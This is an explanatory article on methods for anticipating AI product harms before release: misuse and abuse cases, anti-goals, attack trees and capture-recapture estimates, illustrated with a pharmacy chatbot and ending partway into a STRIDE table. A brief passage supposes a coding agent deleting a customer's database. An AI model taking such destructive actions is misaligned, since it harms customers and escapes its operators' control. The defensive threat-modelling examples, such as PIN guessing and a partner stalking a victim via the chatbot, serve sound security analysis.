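# Anticipating the harms of AI products before release: methods and track record

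## What is harm anticipation, and how can its success be measured?

Harm anticipation is the search, before a product's release, for ways the product could hurt people. The developer may hold a workshop, fill in a form, draw a diagram of the system and ask where each part could fail, or hire outsiders to imagine what a criminal would do with it. The result is a list of possible harms, which the developer can turn into requirements, tests and safeguards. Many of the techniques come from safety engineering and computer security. For example, *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) applies threat modelling to AI. Threat modelling is the security practice of searching systematically for ways someone could attack or misuse a system.

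The main argument for looking for harms before release is that AI development moves quickly. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, point out that developers keep deploying new kinds of machine-learning system, often without strong regulatory barriers. Anyone who waits for a harm to appear may be studying a system that its developer has already replaced.

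### Harm, misuse and accident

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm narrowly, as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This narrow definition of harm leaves out much of what people complain about in AI products, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds violations of human rights and labour law and the disruption of critical infrastructure, and counts psychological harm as harm to health. The definition affects any later measurement, because a team using the narrow one can overlook every case of discrimination and still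 achieve what it set out to do.

Intended use is use that follows the supplier's information or, where the supplier gives none, the way people generally use such things. Misuse, in the broad sense, is any other use, whether hostile or not. ISO/IEC have in mind the readily predictable behaviour of ordinary people, including children and the elderly, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is also a legal term in AI regulation. An accident is harm that nobody meant to cause. One event can be both misuse and an accident, because misuse depends on how someone used the product and an accident depends on what they intended. For example, a patient who takes advice on doses from a shop's customer-service chatbot is misusing it, and if the advice injures the patient, the injury is an accident. In Galinkin's example of hostile misuse, an attacker could put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed sign to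 make a Tesla's cruise control read it as 85.

### From foreseeing a harm to preventing it

Anticipating a harm differs from testing for it. A tester runs the product to check whether a particular thing happens, so someone must first decide what to check. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. A benchmark's builders decide in advance which harms, attacks and contexts it covers, and its scores cannot show whether these match the harms that follow release. One parallel the paper draws is with the exclusion of women from clinical trials. The trials were valid for the people who took part, and the failure stayed hidden until someone looked from outside the trials.

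Testing can also add to the list, since a tester who watches an AI agent work through ordinary tasks may see it do something that nobody had thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) doubt that a developer can anticipate, or even observe, every failure of such a system before release.

Prevention takes more than either activity. The ISO/IEC procedure begins by identifying the likely users and anyone else the product affects, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard. The next steps are to estimate the risk, reduce it if it is not tolerable, and validate the measures. For a single harm, this means five things have to happen: someone thinks of the harm, judges it serious, tests for it and adds a safeguard, and the safeguard works.

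Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on customers' machines. An engineer suggests that the agent might delete a customer's database. Her colleagues have to agree that this is likely enough, or bad enough, to spend time on. Someone then has to build a practice environment with a database and see what the agent does. If it deletes the data, the company has to respond, for example by requiring the agent to ask before it erases anything. This safeguard has to keep working after release, when customers tire of the questions and approve every request.

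ISO/IEC warn from experience that even well-designed guards can fail and that users may ignore instructions, so they advise designers to remove the hazard itself wherever they can. For an AI agent that might delete databases, that would mean not giving it permission to do so.

Each step can fail, which lowers the chance that the whole process succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A perfect list of harms would raise the first step's chance of success to 100%, but the overall chance to only about 41%. An experiment in which people write better lists is therefore evidence about the first step, and the other four need separate evidence.

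### Four outcomes and a poor record

After release, each possible harm falls into one of four groups.

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone foresaw it** | The chain broke at a later step | A safeguard worked, or the harm was never likely |
| **Nobody foresaw it** | A miss | Luck, a safeguard meant for something else, or a harm still to come |

Only the cases in the left-hand column produce incidents, which are recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Suppose a company fears that its chatbot will help someone make a poison, blocks such requests, and hears of no poisoning. The block may have saved a life, or nobody might have tried, or the chatbot's answers might have been useless. No incident is recorded in any of these cases, nor when a company does nothing and is lucky.

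Near misses are a partial exception, since they show a harm that almost happened. Record-keepers disagree on how to classify them. Perset and Aranda class a near miss as a hazard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a public catalogue whose editors count "near harm" as an incident, so it lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as Incident 8.

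Even harms that occurred are hard to count. The catalogue's editors rely on third-party reports, which are often incomplete, and must decide what counts as a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues cannot say exactly when the harm began or ended, or whether it was one incident or one per family. Some harms are spread so thinly across a society that they can't be seen in any individual case.

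Incident counts also have to be compared with use, because a developer's incidents may increase even while its safeguards improve. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of chatbots and self-harm. Estimated incidents rose from one period to the next, but estimated use rose much faster, so harm per use fell.

The other half of the comparison, what someone foresaw, is just as hard to pin down, because a vague warning fits almost any harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in their filings to the US securities regulator. It counted an incident as missed if the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The share of incidents missed was 50% when risks were sorted into 24 types,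 42% when they were sorted into seven broad domains, and 26% when a mention of any AI harm was enough. The companies' foresight was the same in all three cases. Even with 24 types, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Filings to investors are an imperfect guide to what engineers had in mind. A very strict standard also fails, because a person writing in advance can name only a kind of harm, not the specific event. The fairest approach is probably to decide, before looking at the incidents, how specific a warning must be, especially since people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it (hindsight bias).

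### Precision and recall

Reviewers can score a list of harms without waiting for incidents by measuring its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reported harms that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid harms that the team found. If a team reports 25 possible harms for a product and reviewers judge that 20 of them could really happen, the list's precision is 20/25, or 80%. If the product has 50 valid harms in all, the list's recall is 20/50, or 40%.

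A team can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse. If the team had brainstormed 200 entries, 40 of them valid, recall would have doubled to 80%, but precision would have dropped to 20%, and someone would have had to read 160 useless entries to find the good ones. Neither measure accounts for severity, so a team that lists 49 minor harms and misses the only fatal one still has a recall of 98%.

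Reviewers can work out precision by checking each entry on the list of predicted harms. Recall also requires the total number of actual harms, which nobody knows for a real product. Researchers can ask experts to write a reference list, but recall then measures agreement with the harms those experts thought of.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists have the same difficulty with wild animals, and they address it with capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch are marked, the population must be small. The method was first applied to software inspection in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. In an inspection, several people separately read the same document or code and note its defects, so each inspector's list corresponds to one batch of animals.

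Let a second team study the product from the example above and find 15 valid harms, of which the first team had also found 6. The first team thus found 6/15, or 40%, of the second team's harms. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the harms there are, the first team found 40% of those as well, and its 20 harms are 40% of 50. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two teams found, m is the number they share and N is the estimated total. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different harms, so an estimated 21 remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, get to the missing harms directly. The first team alone found 14 and the second alone found 9, and if the teams' finds are independent, the number that both missed is 14 × 9 / 6 = 21.

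With numbers this small the formula can be biased, and a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 47. The overlap is a bigger worry, because somebody has to decide whether "leaks private data" on one list and "reveals a user's address" on the other are the same harm. With 5 shared harms the estimate is 60, and with 7 it is 43.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two teams find harms independently. Suppose the product has 30 further harms that only a Turkish speaker would notice, and neither team includes a Turkish speaker. The two lists and their overlap of 6 would stay the same, so the formula would still give 50 when the true total is 80, because it can estimate only the number of harms that the teams had some chance of finding.

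The estimate can also be too low when both teams tend to miss the same harms, even if each sometimes finds them. Suppose there are 60 harms, and each team has a 0.6 chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 21 harms, and about 11 of these, nearly all easy, are found by both. The estimated total is then 21 × 21 / 11, or about 40. Together the teams have found about 31 harms, which they believe is more than three quarters of the total but is barely half. Colleagues with the same training and checklist are likely to underestimate the total in this way. Teams that divide the work, with one considering attackers and the other accidents, greatly overestimate it because they find few of the same harms.

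In tests on software, capture-recapture has tended to underestimate the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the estimates come out too low because the method's assumptions do not fully hold in software development. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, used inspections by professionals at NASA of eight requirements documents whose defects were already on record. The median estimates were consistently too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%.

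El-Emam and Laitenberger judge the two-person version more favourably because they apply a less demanding standard. An inspector mainly needs to know whether to inspect the document again. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice. Suppose an organisation wants its inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, and they find 20 out of 30. An estimate of 24 defects in total is a fifth too low, but the document correctly passes with either figure. The underestimate matters more near the threshold. If the inspectors had found only 15 of the 30, the same estimate would have put their share at 63% instead of 50%, and they would have stopped too soon.

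Harms from AI products are probably harder to estimate than defects in a document, because people keep finding new uses for a product, and with them new harms, while a document stays the same during inspection. Li and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability that the next thing an AI system does will include a kind of failure its testers have not yet seen, which avoids having to estimate the total. A developer can keep testing until that limit is low enough. The test tasks have to resemble real use or differ from it in known ways. A very rare failure adds almost nothing to this probability, however severe it would be.

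## How are misuse cases and abuse cases written?

Engineers who try to imagine every possible attack on a product can spend a lot of time without making progress. Dashti and Radomirović (2018) argue in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* that engineers need a starting point. A description of the product's ordinary uses can provide one. Around 2000, two pairs of software security researchers developed ways to derive harmful uses from ordinary ones. One pair wrote "abuse cases" and the other "misuse cases", and both started from use cases, documents that many software teams were already writing.

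A use case describes one complete way in which someone uses a system to reach a goal. McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999), give the example of checking a bank balance at a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, types the PIN, chooses an account, reads the balance and takes the card back. The description also covers exceptions, such as the machine keeping the card after three wrong PINs. "Customer" is a role, or "actor", that stands for anyone who uses the machine in this way. Another machine can also be an actor. In a use case diagram, stick figures represent actors, ovals represent use cases, and lines connect actors to the use cases they take part in.

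Use cases work well for describing what a system should do, but security is harder to express this way because customers' security concerns are mostly about what should not happen.

### Abuse cases

McDermott and Fox wrote for developers who had to build secure products but weren't security specialists and could not easily follow the field's mathematical models. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in it. The harm has to be actual, so an intruder who gets hold of a session key, the temporary secret that protects one encrypted conversation, has not completed an abuse case until they do something harmful with it, such as posting it on a public website. Each abuse case includes a short statement of the harm in the users' own terms.

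The paper's main example is an online laboratory where students practise breaking into computers. The analysts draw the ordinary use cases first and the abuse cases one step later, on a separate diagram.

In McDermott and Fox's method, analysts start with the actors. For every ordinary actor who might turn hostile, they add a hostile counterpart, such as a Malicious Student who copies a classmate's work. Then they add outsiders. Ordinary use cases contain little detail about their actors, but McDermott and Fox want a description of each attacker's resources, skills and objectives. Their "Script Kiddie" works alone with tools that other people made, wants to show off, and will spend about 24 hours on a given system. Their "Nazgul", a name from Tolkien, works for an organisation with a budget for doing harm, can design operating systems, and may spend 90 days on one attack.

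Designers use these details later when they try to show that an abuse cannot succeed, which McDermott and Fox call refuting the abuse case. In 1999 they thought a designer could argue that a 40-bit encryption key was enough to stop a Script Kiddie, but not a Nazgul. Testers can also use the descriptions to put together a team with the attacker's skills and resources and have it attack the system.

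Next, the analysts name what each attacker might do and, once they know enough about the system's structure, describe it. The description includes the privilege that the attacker abuses. Someone with total control of a computer can do anything with it, so an abuse case that assumes total control doesn't help designers with simpler attacks. The analysts therefore look for the least privilege needed to cause the harm, and list the range from there up to the most they intend to deal with. A Script Kiddie who wants to read the laboratory's exercises might need only one session as an ordinary student. At the top of the range, the same person installs altered system software with an administrator's rights.

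At this stage nobody knows where the system's flaws will be, so an abuse case covers a whole family of interactions. McDermott and Fox draw the family as a tree, with the system as the root, its parts as the branches, and the things the attacker wants as the leaves. The drawing resembles part of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into ways of reaching it. One path leads from the laboratory through a target computer and its file manager to the instructions for an exercise. Other paths go through the text editor or the debugger, and a flaw in any of these could let the attacker in.

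Finally, the analysts check granularity and completeness. The cases should all have about the same level of detail, so two password thefts that differ only in which command program the thief used should usually be one case. For completeness, the analysts confirm that every case ends in harm and has a version with the least privilege. They also look for any critical abuse they have left out. McDermott and Fox suggest only rereading the documents and asking users and customers, which may turn up a missing case but doesn't provide an estimate of the list's recall.

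McDermott and Fox had only limited experience with abuse cases when they described the method. They deliberately left the cases ambiguous and incomplete to make them easy to understand, and they advised against relying on them alone for products that need high assurance.

### Misuse cases

The Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl introduced misuse cases in 2000. Their 2001 paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, defines a misuse case as "a function that the system should not allow". It is the inverse of a use case, a completed sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. The person who starts it is the misuser. Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation* quotes a later definition by Sindre and Opdahl in which a misuser can act "either intentionally or inadvertently", so a careless customer can be one.

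Sindre and Opdahl put ordinary use and misuse in the same diagram and invert the colours of the misuse cases and misusers. They use a single diagram because attackers can often carry out much of an attack with a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, a crook floods the system by repeatedly registering as a customer. An "includes" arrow from the misuse case to the ordinary use case shows that the misuse case makes use of the ordinary one.

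The first version of the notation also had arrows labelled "prevents" and "detects", which ran from a protective use case to the misuse case it was meant to stop or notice. According to Røstad, the pair later replaced these with "mitigates" and added "threatens", taking both labels from the requirements engineer Ian Alexander. The "threatens" arrow runs from a misuse case to the use case it endangers. Røstad prefers "mitigates" to "prevents" because a countermeasure is unlikely to remove a threat entirely.

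The diagram gives an overview, and most of the content goes into a text template with about 20 fields. The "basic path" is the usual course of events, ending in the misuser's success. "Capture points" are ways to prevent or detect the misuse along that path. "Preconditions" are facts that the system can guarantee, while "assumptions" are facts outside its control. Making any of these facts false would stop that form of the misuse. In the online shop, for instance, one way to steal the operator's password works only if the operator can log on over the network. Sindre and Opdahl consider a name and a brief description enough early in a project.

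They advise analysts to start with the ordinary users and what they want, for a simple reason: "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". They later set out five steps that lead from assets to requirements:

1. Identify the assets that need protection.
2. Set security goals for each asset.
3. Identify the threats to each goal, writing them as misuse cases.
4. Analyse the risk of each threat.
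5. Write the security requirements.

The last step should leave design choices open. Sindre and Opdahl treat the customer's wish that something not happen as a requirement, and the way to prevent it as design. For example, it is a requirement that strangers must not read card numbers, and encrypting the numbers is one possible design. An analyst who writes "encrypt" too early may rule out a better one, such as not storing the numbers at all.

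The two methods complement each other because McDermott and Fox give more detail about the attacker, and Sindre and Opdahl give more about the course of the attack. But van Deursen and Cannegieter, who write for practitioners, report that neither method is in common use yet.

### Move and countermove

A single round of misuse cases can miss how an attacker will respond to the safeguards. *Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) therefore treats the analysis as a game like chess, in which each side plans for the other's best move. In its example, White is a driver who wants to use a car, and Black is a thief who wants to steal it. White locks the doors, but Black breaks in and short-circuits the ignition. White then needs a lock on the transmission, or a key that sends the car a digital code. With each exchange the analysis moves from the whole car towards its components, and a problem that first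 seemed to need only mechanical locks ends up requiring software.

Alexander notes in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements* that a countermeasure can also create a new threat, which the engineers then have to analyse too. This process has no natural end. Alexander considers it wishful thinking to aim at neutralising every threat, and accepts a partial safeguard if it gives a realistic increase in protection at a reasonable cost.

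The opponent in a misuse case need not be human. One of Alexander's diagrams shows the weather as an agent that intends to make a car skid, with traction control as the countermeasure. People are good at guessing what an enemy will do, and pretending that the weather is an enemy lets them use that skill to anticipate accidents.

### A pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refills. Customers will identify themselves by name and date of birth, as they do at the counter. The assets include the customers' health, their privacy and the medicines. The goals are to reveal what a patient takes only to that patient, to get the medicine to the right person, and to avoid giving answers that harm anyone who follows them.

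There are two use cases:

- **Check an order.** A customer gives her name and date of birth and asks about an order. The chatbot names the medicine, tells her whether it is ready, and gives the branch that has it.
- **Request a refill.** A customer identifies himself and picks a repeat prescription. The chatbot checks that he has refills left, asks which branch should prepare the medicine, and places the order.

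The analysts then ask how each of these could go wrong, and write three misuse cases:

- **Get advice on a dose.** While ordering a refill, a customer mentions that he has missed two tablets and asks whether to take three tonight. The chatbot tells him to go ahead, and the dose makes him ill.
- **Divert a refill.** An outsider buys a list of names and dates of birth from a data leak. She orders a stranger's strong painkillers, has them sent to a branch across town, and collects them. The patient later finds that he has no refills left.
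- **Spy on a partner's medicines.** An abusive man uses the chatbot to find out what his partner takes and where she collects it.

The customer in the first case means no harm. Van Deursen and Cannegieter call cases about confused users' mistakes "confuse cases". Analysts can easily overlook the third case if they think of attackers as strangers with technical skills. IBM's *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling* lists six things that someone might use technology to do to a vulnerable person: manipulate, isolate, spy on, undermine, scare and embarrass them. An analyst can check each use case against all six. For example, a man who wanted to control his partner could request her refill at a branch she can't reach.

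Here is the third misuse case in Sindre and Opdahl's template, without the fields for author, date and level of detail.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Spy on a partner's medicines |
| Summary | A man learns from the chatbot what his partner takes and where she collects it. |
| Basic path | 1. He opens the chatbot on his own phone. 2. He gives her name and date of birth. 3. He asks whether "my order" is ready. 4. The chatbot names a contraceptive pill and the branch. |
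| Alternative path | He picks up her unlocked phone and asks in the app, where she has already logged in. |
| Extension point | After step 4, he goes to the branch and waits for her. |
| Capture points | Step 2: demand something that he does not know or have. Step 4: leave out the medicine and the branch. |
| Trigger | He becomes suspicious, or she leaves him. |
| Preconditions | The chatbot accepts a name and date of birth as proof of identity. It names medicines and branches. |
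| Assumptions | He knows her date of birth and which chain she uses. |
| Worst-case threat | He stops her from taking the pill, or finds her and injures her. She never learns how he knew. |
| Wanted guarantee | He learns nothing from the chatbot about her medicines or where she will be. |
| Related business rule | Staff at the counter may discuss an order with anyone who gives the right name and date of birth. |
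| Misuser profile | Lives or has lived with her. No technical skill, plenty of time, and frequent access to her phone. |
| Stakeholders and threats | Customer: violence, loss of privacy, loss of treatment. Chain: breach of confidentiality, loss of trust. |
| Scope | The chatbot, the branches and the customer's home. |

The business rule entry shows that the problem existed before the chatbot. The man could have asked at the counter, although he would have had to pass for a woman or explain himself there. Sindre and Opdahl include this field because a misuse case sometimes exposes a weak rule.

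McDermott and Fox's questions about privilege are useful here too. The man does harm only when he reads the answer, not when he gets past the identity check. He needs at least her name and date of birth, which nearly every partner knows. At most, he might have her phone and all her passwords.

The chain's first countermeasure is to have the chatbot text a code to the customer's phone before it answers. This stops the outsider with the leaked list and keeps the partner from using his own phone, but he can still pick up hers and read the code.

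The code can also create a new vulnerability. If the chatbot sends a code only to people it has on file and tells everyone else that it cannot find them, anyone can use it to find out who the chain's customers are. Dashti and Radomirović find the same flaw in an imaginary political party's website, where the registration form rejects any email address that already has an account and so reveals who has joined. They fix it by having the site email the address in either case. Then they notice that a prankster could use the form to send people endless emails, so the site also has to limit the number. The chatbot could likewise tell everyone that it has sent a code if it has their number on file.

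This still doesn't stop the man who has his partner's phone. It may be better to remove part of the function. Sindre and Opdahl point out that the real cost of a use case includes protecting against the misuse it makes possible, and that dropping the use case is sometimes cheaper. The chatbot could confirm only that an order is ready. Most customers know what they ordered and where they asked to collect it, so they would lose little.

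Stricter checks can hurt honest users, and Alexander also wants designers to record this conflict. A woman who orders refills for her elderly father gives his name and date of birth, and the abusive partner gives the same details for his victim. The chain could let customers register a helper, but a controlling partner may insist on being registered as the helper.

The chain might settle on these requirements:

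1. The chatbot must not reveal a customer's medicines, branch or past orders to anyone else, even someone who knows her personal details or is holding her phone.
2. Nobody but the patient or a registered helper may change where a refill goes.
3. The chatbot must not tell customers how much medicine to take.
4. A stranger must not be able to find out from the chatbot whether someone is a customer.
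5. A customer must be able to remove a helper without the helper finding out from the chain.

Each requirement leads to a test. For the first, a tester who knows a colleague's name and date of birth could take the colleague's unlocked phone for five minutes and try to find out what medicines the colleague takes. The chain should also keep the misuse cases after release. If thieves begin to share instructions for diverting refills, its engineers can look up that misuse case, raise their estimate of the risk, and review the safeguards linked to it. The capture points may include a stronger safeguard that the engineers rejected earlier as too expensive.

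### A bounded system

The pharmacy example works because the chatbot has two functions and the analysts can name what needs protecting and who might threaten it. Both methods depend on having this information. McDermott and Fox build each part of the abuse case model from the corresponding part of the use case model. Røstad's first step is to list the system's functions and users, because an analyst needs that list to begin identifying attackers or weak spots.

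The list of actors also has to include insiders, and Røstad's extension of the notation gives them a separate symbol. Hospital staff, for example, can override the access controls on patient records in an emergency. The override has to be available at all times, so a curious nurse can use it to snoop. An analyst who considered only outside attackers would probably miss this.

Dashti and Radomirović go furthest and recommend that every misuse case include at least one of the system's listed use cases. They call a misuse case that includes none an "orphan". Their example is a published misuse case, "overflow attack", in which someone types too much text into a login form. The attack depends on how programmers build the form and would fit almost any system, so writing it down reveals nothing about the system being studied. Programmers still have to guard against it, but Dashti and Radomirović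 think they should do so later, using existing lists of common flaws.

The rule keeps the analysis focused, but it ties the misuse cases to the list of uses. Suppose the pharmacy builds its chatbot on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks. Unless the chain restricts it, the chatbot may also write a school essay, translate a threatening letter or explain which medicines are dangerous with alcohol. None of these is in the two use cases, so an analyst who follows either method has no reason to ask who might misuse them. Adding a third use case called "Ask anything" would hardly help, because it has no particular steps to examine.

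## What do methods that start from attackers, system parts or failures add?

Misuse cases start from a list of uses. With other methods, an analyst starts from what an attacker wants, goes through a diagram of the system's parts, draws cards from a deck, or asks how the system could cause harm without an attacker.

### Starting from what an attacker wants

Some engineers describe a system by its goals. They break a large goal, such as getting the right medicine to each patient, into smaller ones until a single person or program can achieve each of them. In 2004 van Lamsweerde, in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, applied the same procedure to attackers. An anti-goal is an attacker's goal, broken down into the conditions that would let the attacker reach it. The analyst works through six steps, which usually overlap:

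1. Take a security goal, such as keeping account details from strangers, and negate it. The result is the first anti-goal.
2. Ask who would benefit from it.
3. Ask why they would want it. The answer is a larger anti-goal, which the attacker may be able to reach in other ways too.
4. Ask how they could achieve it, and keep breaking the anti-goals down until each remaining condition is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the system.
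5. Work out which parts of the system the attacker can observe or control.
6. Match each of the attacker's actions to the ability it requires, such as eavesdropping or searching through numbers.

Negating a goal gives the analyst a specific starting point, and van Lamsweerde finds it easier to think first about what people want from a system than about what they don't want.

The method has a logical core. Let G be a goal and Dom a set of known facts about the world. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

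{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G and Dom ⊭ ¬O.

The first part means that O and the facts together imply that the goal fails. The second means that the facts do not rule O out. An analyst can therefore start from "the goal fails" and reason backwards through the facts to find conditions that would cause the failure.

In van Lamsweerde's main example, a bank wants to keep strangers from knowing both an account number and its PIN. A thief who has the account number can try one PIN after another, and banks usually stop this by allowing only about three attempts. But the backwards reasoning also reveals the reverse attack, in which the thief tries one PIN on thousands of account numbers and never tries the same account twice. Researchers had already reported a real attack of this kind. The bank therefore has to limit how many accounts a PIN can be tried on, as well as how many PINs can be tried on an account.

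Asking who might want to cause a harm can also change how likely it seems. An analyst who thinks only of accidents would dismiss the chance of several planes hitting neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, even though terrorists could plan it.

The best-known diagram of this type is the attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it on the branches. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. For example, opening a safe is an OR node because a burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which is an AND node because the burglar must get the owner to say the combination and be listening at the time. *Foundations of Attack Trees* connects attack trees to the older fault trees of safety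 engineering, which show how failures combine to cause an accident.

The analyst can then use the tree to calculate the cost of the cheapest attack. If each leaf has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to make threats is now cheaper.

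The arithmetic covers only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier advises listing every attack one can think of, repeating this for each branch, and then passing the tree to someone else, a process that may take several months. He admits the analyst may still miss one. Because an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, a forgotten alternative can make the true cost lower than the calculated one, but not higher.

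### Finding the attackers

When analysts ask who would benefit, they tend to think of thieves and hackers, and can easily miss others. In *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting*, Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos search more systematically using i*, a language for drawing who depends on whom for what. They start with an ordinary model of the people, organisations and programs involved, then treat each one as a possible attacker, "guilty until proven innocent".

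The analyst treats each actor in turn as an attacker who keeps the abilities, access and relationships of the legitimate role. A family doctor can read patients' records, for example, so a dishonest one could sell them. The analyst then asks how the actor could fail the people or systems that depend on it, and traces the damage along the chain of dependencies. In the paper's health-care example, an insurer that misuses data from a hospital's software harms the privacy of a patient who deals only with her own handheld device. An attack needs a motive, an ability and a weakness in the system, so the defender tries to remove at least one of them.

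Liu and colleagues apply the same treatment to software agents, which can do harm by misunderstanding an instruction or by serving a malicious person. Van Lamsweerde criticises the method because every attacker in the analysis is an insider. Liu and colleagues can include a hacker only by widening the model to cover the internet that the hacker and the victim share.

In another method, Persona non Grata, the analyst writes a short portrait of an unwanted user, with skills, motives and goals, and then looks at the system from that person's point of view. McDermott and Fox's attacker profiles serve a similar purpose within abuse cases. Cleland-Huang (2014), in *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, is concerned that people often analyse systems only briefly when the need for protection seems obvious, as with systems that hold health records, and end up with generic requirements.

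A portrait directs attention to one kind of person and away from others. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, note that the method tends to find only certain types of threat. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (2017) proposes one remedy, which is to collect portraits from many people. *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus*, which draws on interviews and focus groups with 115 emergency medical practitioners, adds users who mean no harm but still behave in undesirable ways. The pharmacy customer who wants to take three tablets at once would belong in this group.

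### An anti-goal for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy chain has added the texted code to its chatbot, but the chatbot still names medicines. One of the chain's goals is that only a patient and her registered helpers can learn what she takes. Negating this goal gives the anti-goal "learn another customer's prescriptions".

An abusive partner would want this, and so might a blackmailer or a curious employee. Their reasons differ. The partner wants to control one particular woman, while the blackmailer wants money and doesn't mind whose prescriptions he finds. Asking how they could do it leads to this tree:

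- Learn another customer's prescriptions (any one of A, B or C)
  - A. Pass the identity check as the customer (either one)
    - A1. Guess codes for a large number of customers
    - A2. Read the code on the customer's phone
  - B. See the customer's order from one's own account (both)
    - B1. Work out her order number
    - B2. Get the chatbot to look up someone else's order
  - C. Read her stored conversation as a member of staff

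Each leaf depends on a weakness, and each weakness leads to a requirement.

| Leaf | Weakness | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The chatbot counts wrong codes separately for each customer. | The chatbot must also limit wrong codes across all customers. |
| A2 | The chatbot names medicines to anyone who has the code. | The chatbot must not name a medicine on the strength of a texted code alone. |
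| B1 | Order numbers run in sequence. | Nobody must be able to predict an order number. |
| B2 | The chatbot can read every order in the database. | The database must give the chatbot only the orders of the customer who has logged in. |
| C | Staff who check the chatbot's answers can open any conversation. | Staff who check answers must not see who the customer is. |

Leaf A1 is a variant of the bank attack. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so three guesses have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of working on any one customer. A blackmailer with a leaked list of 500,000 customers could expect 500,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 1.5 successes, and would have about a 78% chance of at least one. Half a million unexpected text messages would probably expose the attack, but perhaps not before it had worked. This attack doesn't help the partner, because he cannot choose whose code he guesses.

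B is an AND node, so the chain could block it by fixing either leaf. B2 is the better choice because a check in the database works however someone words a request to the chatbot, while an order number that nobody can guess may still be printed on a paper bag. Van Lamsweerde's method revealed a similar pair of weaknesses at an online music shop, where customers' order numbers were guessable and also appeared in the web address of the order-tracking page.

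Besides removing the weakness, Van Lamsweerde suggests changing the goal, hiding the weakness from the attacker, limiting the damage, or giving the task to someone less vulnerable. For instance, the chain could have a pharmacist answer questions about medicines. The choice depends on how severe and likely the threat is and on what else the chain wants from its chatbot.

As with misuse cases, a new safeguard can create a new threat. If the chatbot stops accepting codes after too many wrong ones, a prankster can lock everyone out by repeatedly entering wrong codes. Van Lamsweerde leaves open when to stop looking for such threats, and he had tried anti-goals on only four cases when he described them.

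### Going through the system part by part

An analyst who doesn't know what attackers want can examine each part of the system in turn. Kohnfelder and Garg proposed STRIDE for this purpose at Microsoft in *The threats to our products* (1999). The name comes from the initials of six categories of threat, and the method still appears in textbooks such as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

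The work begins with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the product, the processes that do the computing, the stores that hold data, and the flows of data between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the developer trusts to different degrees. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, lists the kinds of part that each category can affect. The pharmacy examples below are illustrations.

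| Threat | Example at the pharmacy | Parts it can affect |
|---|---|---|
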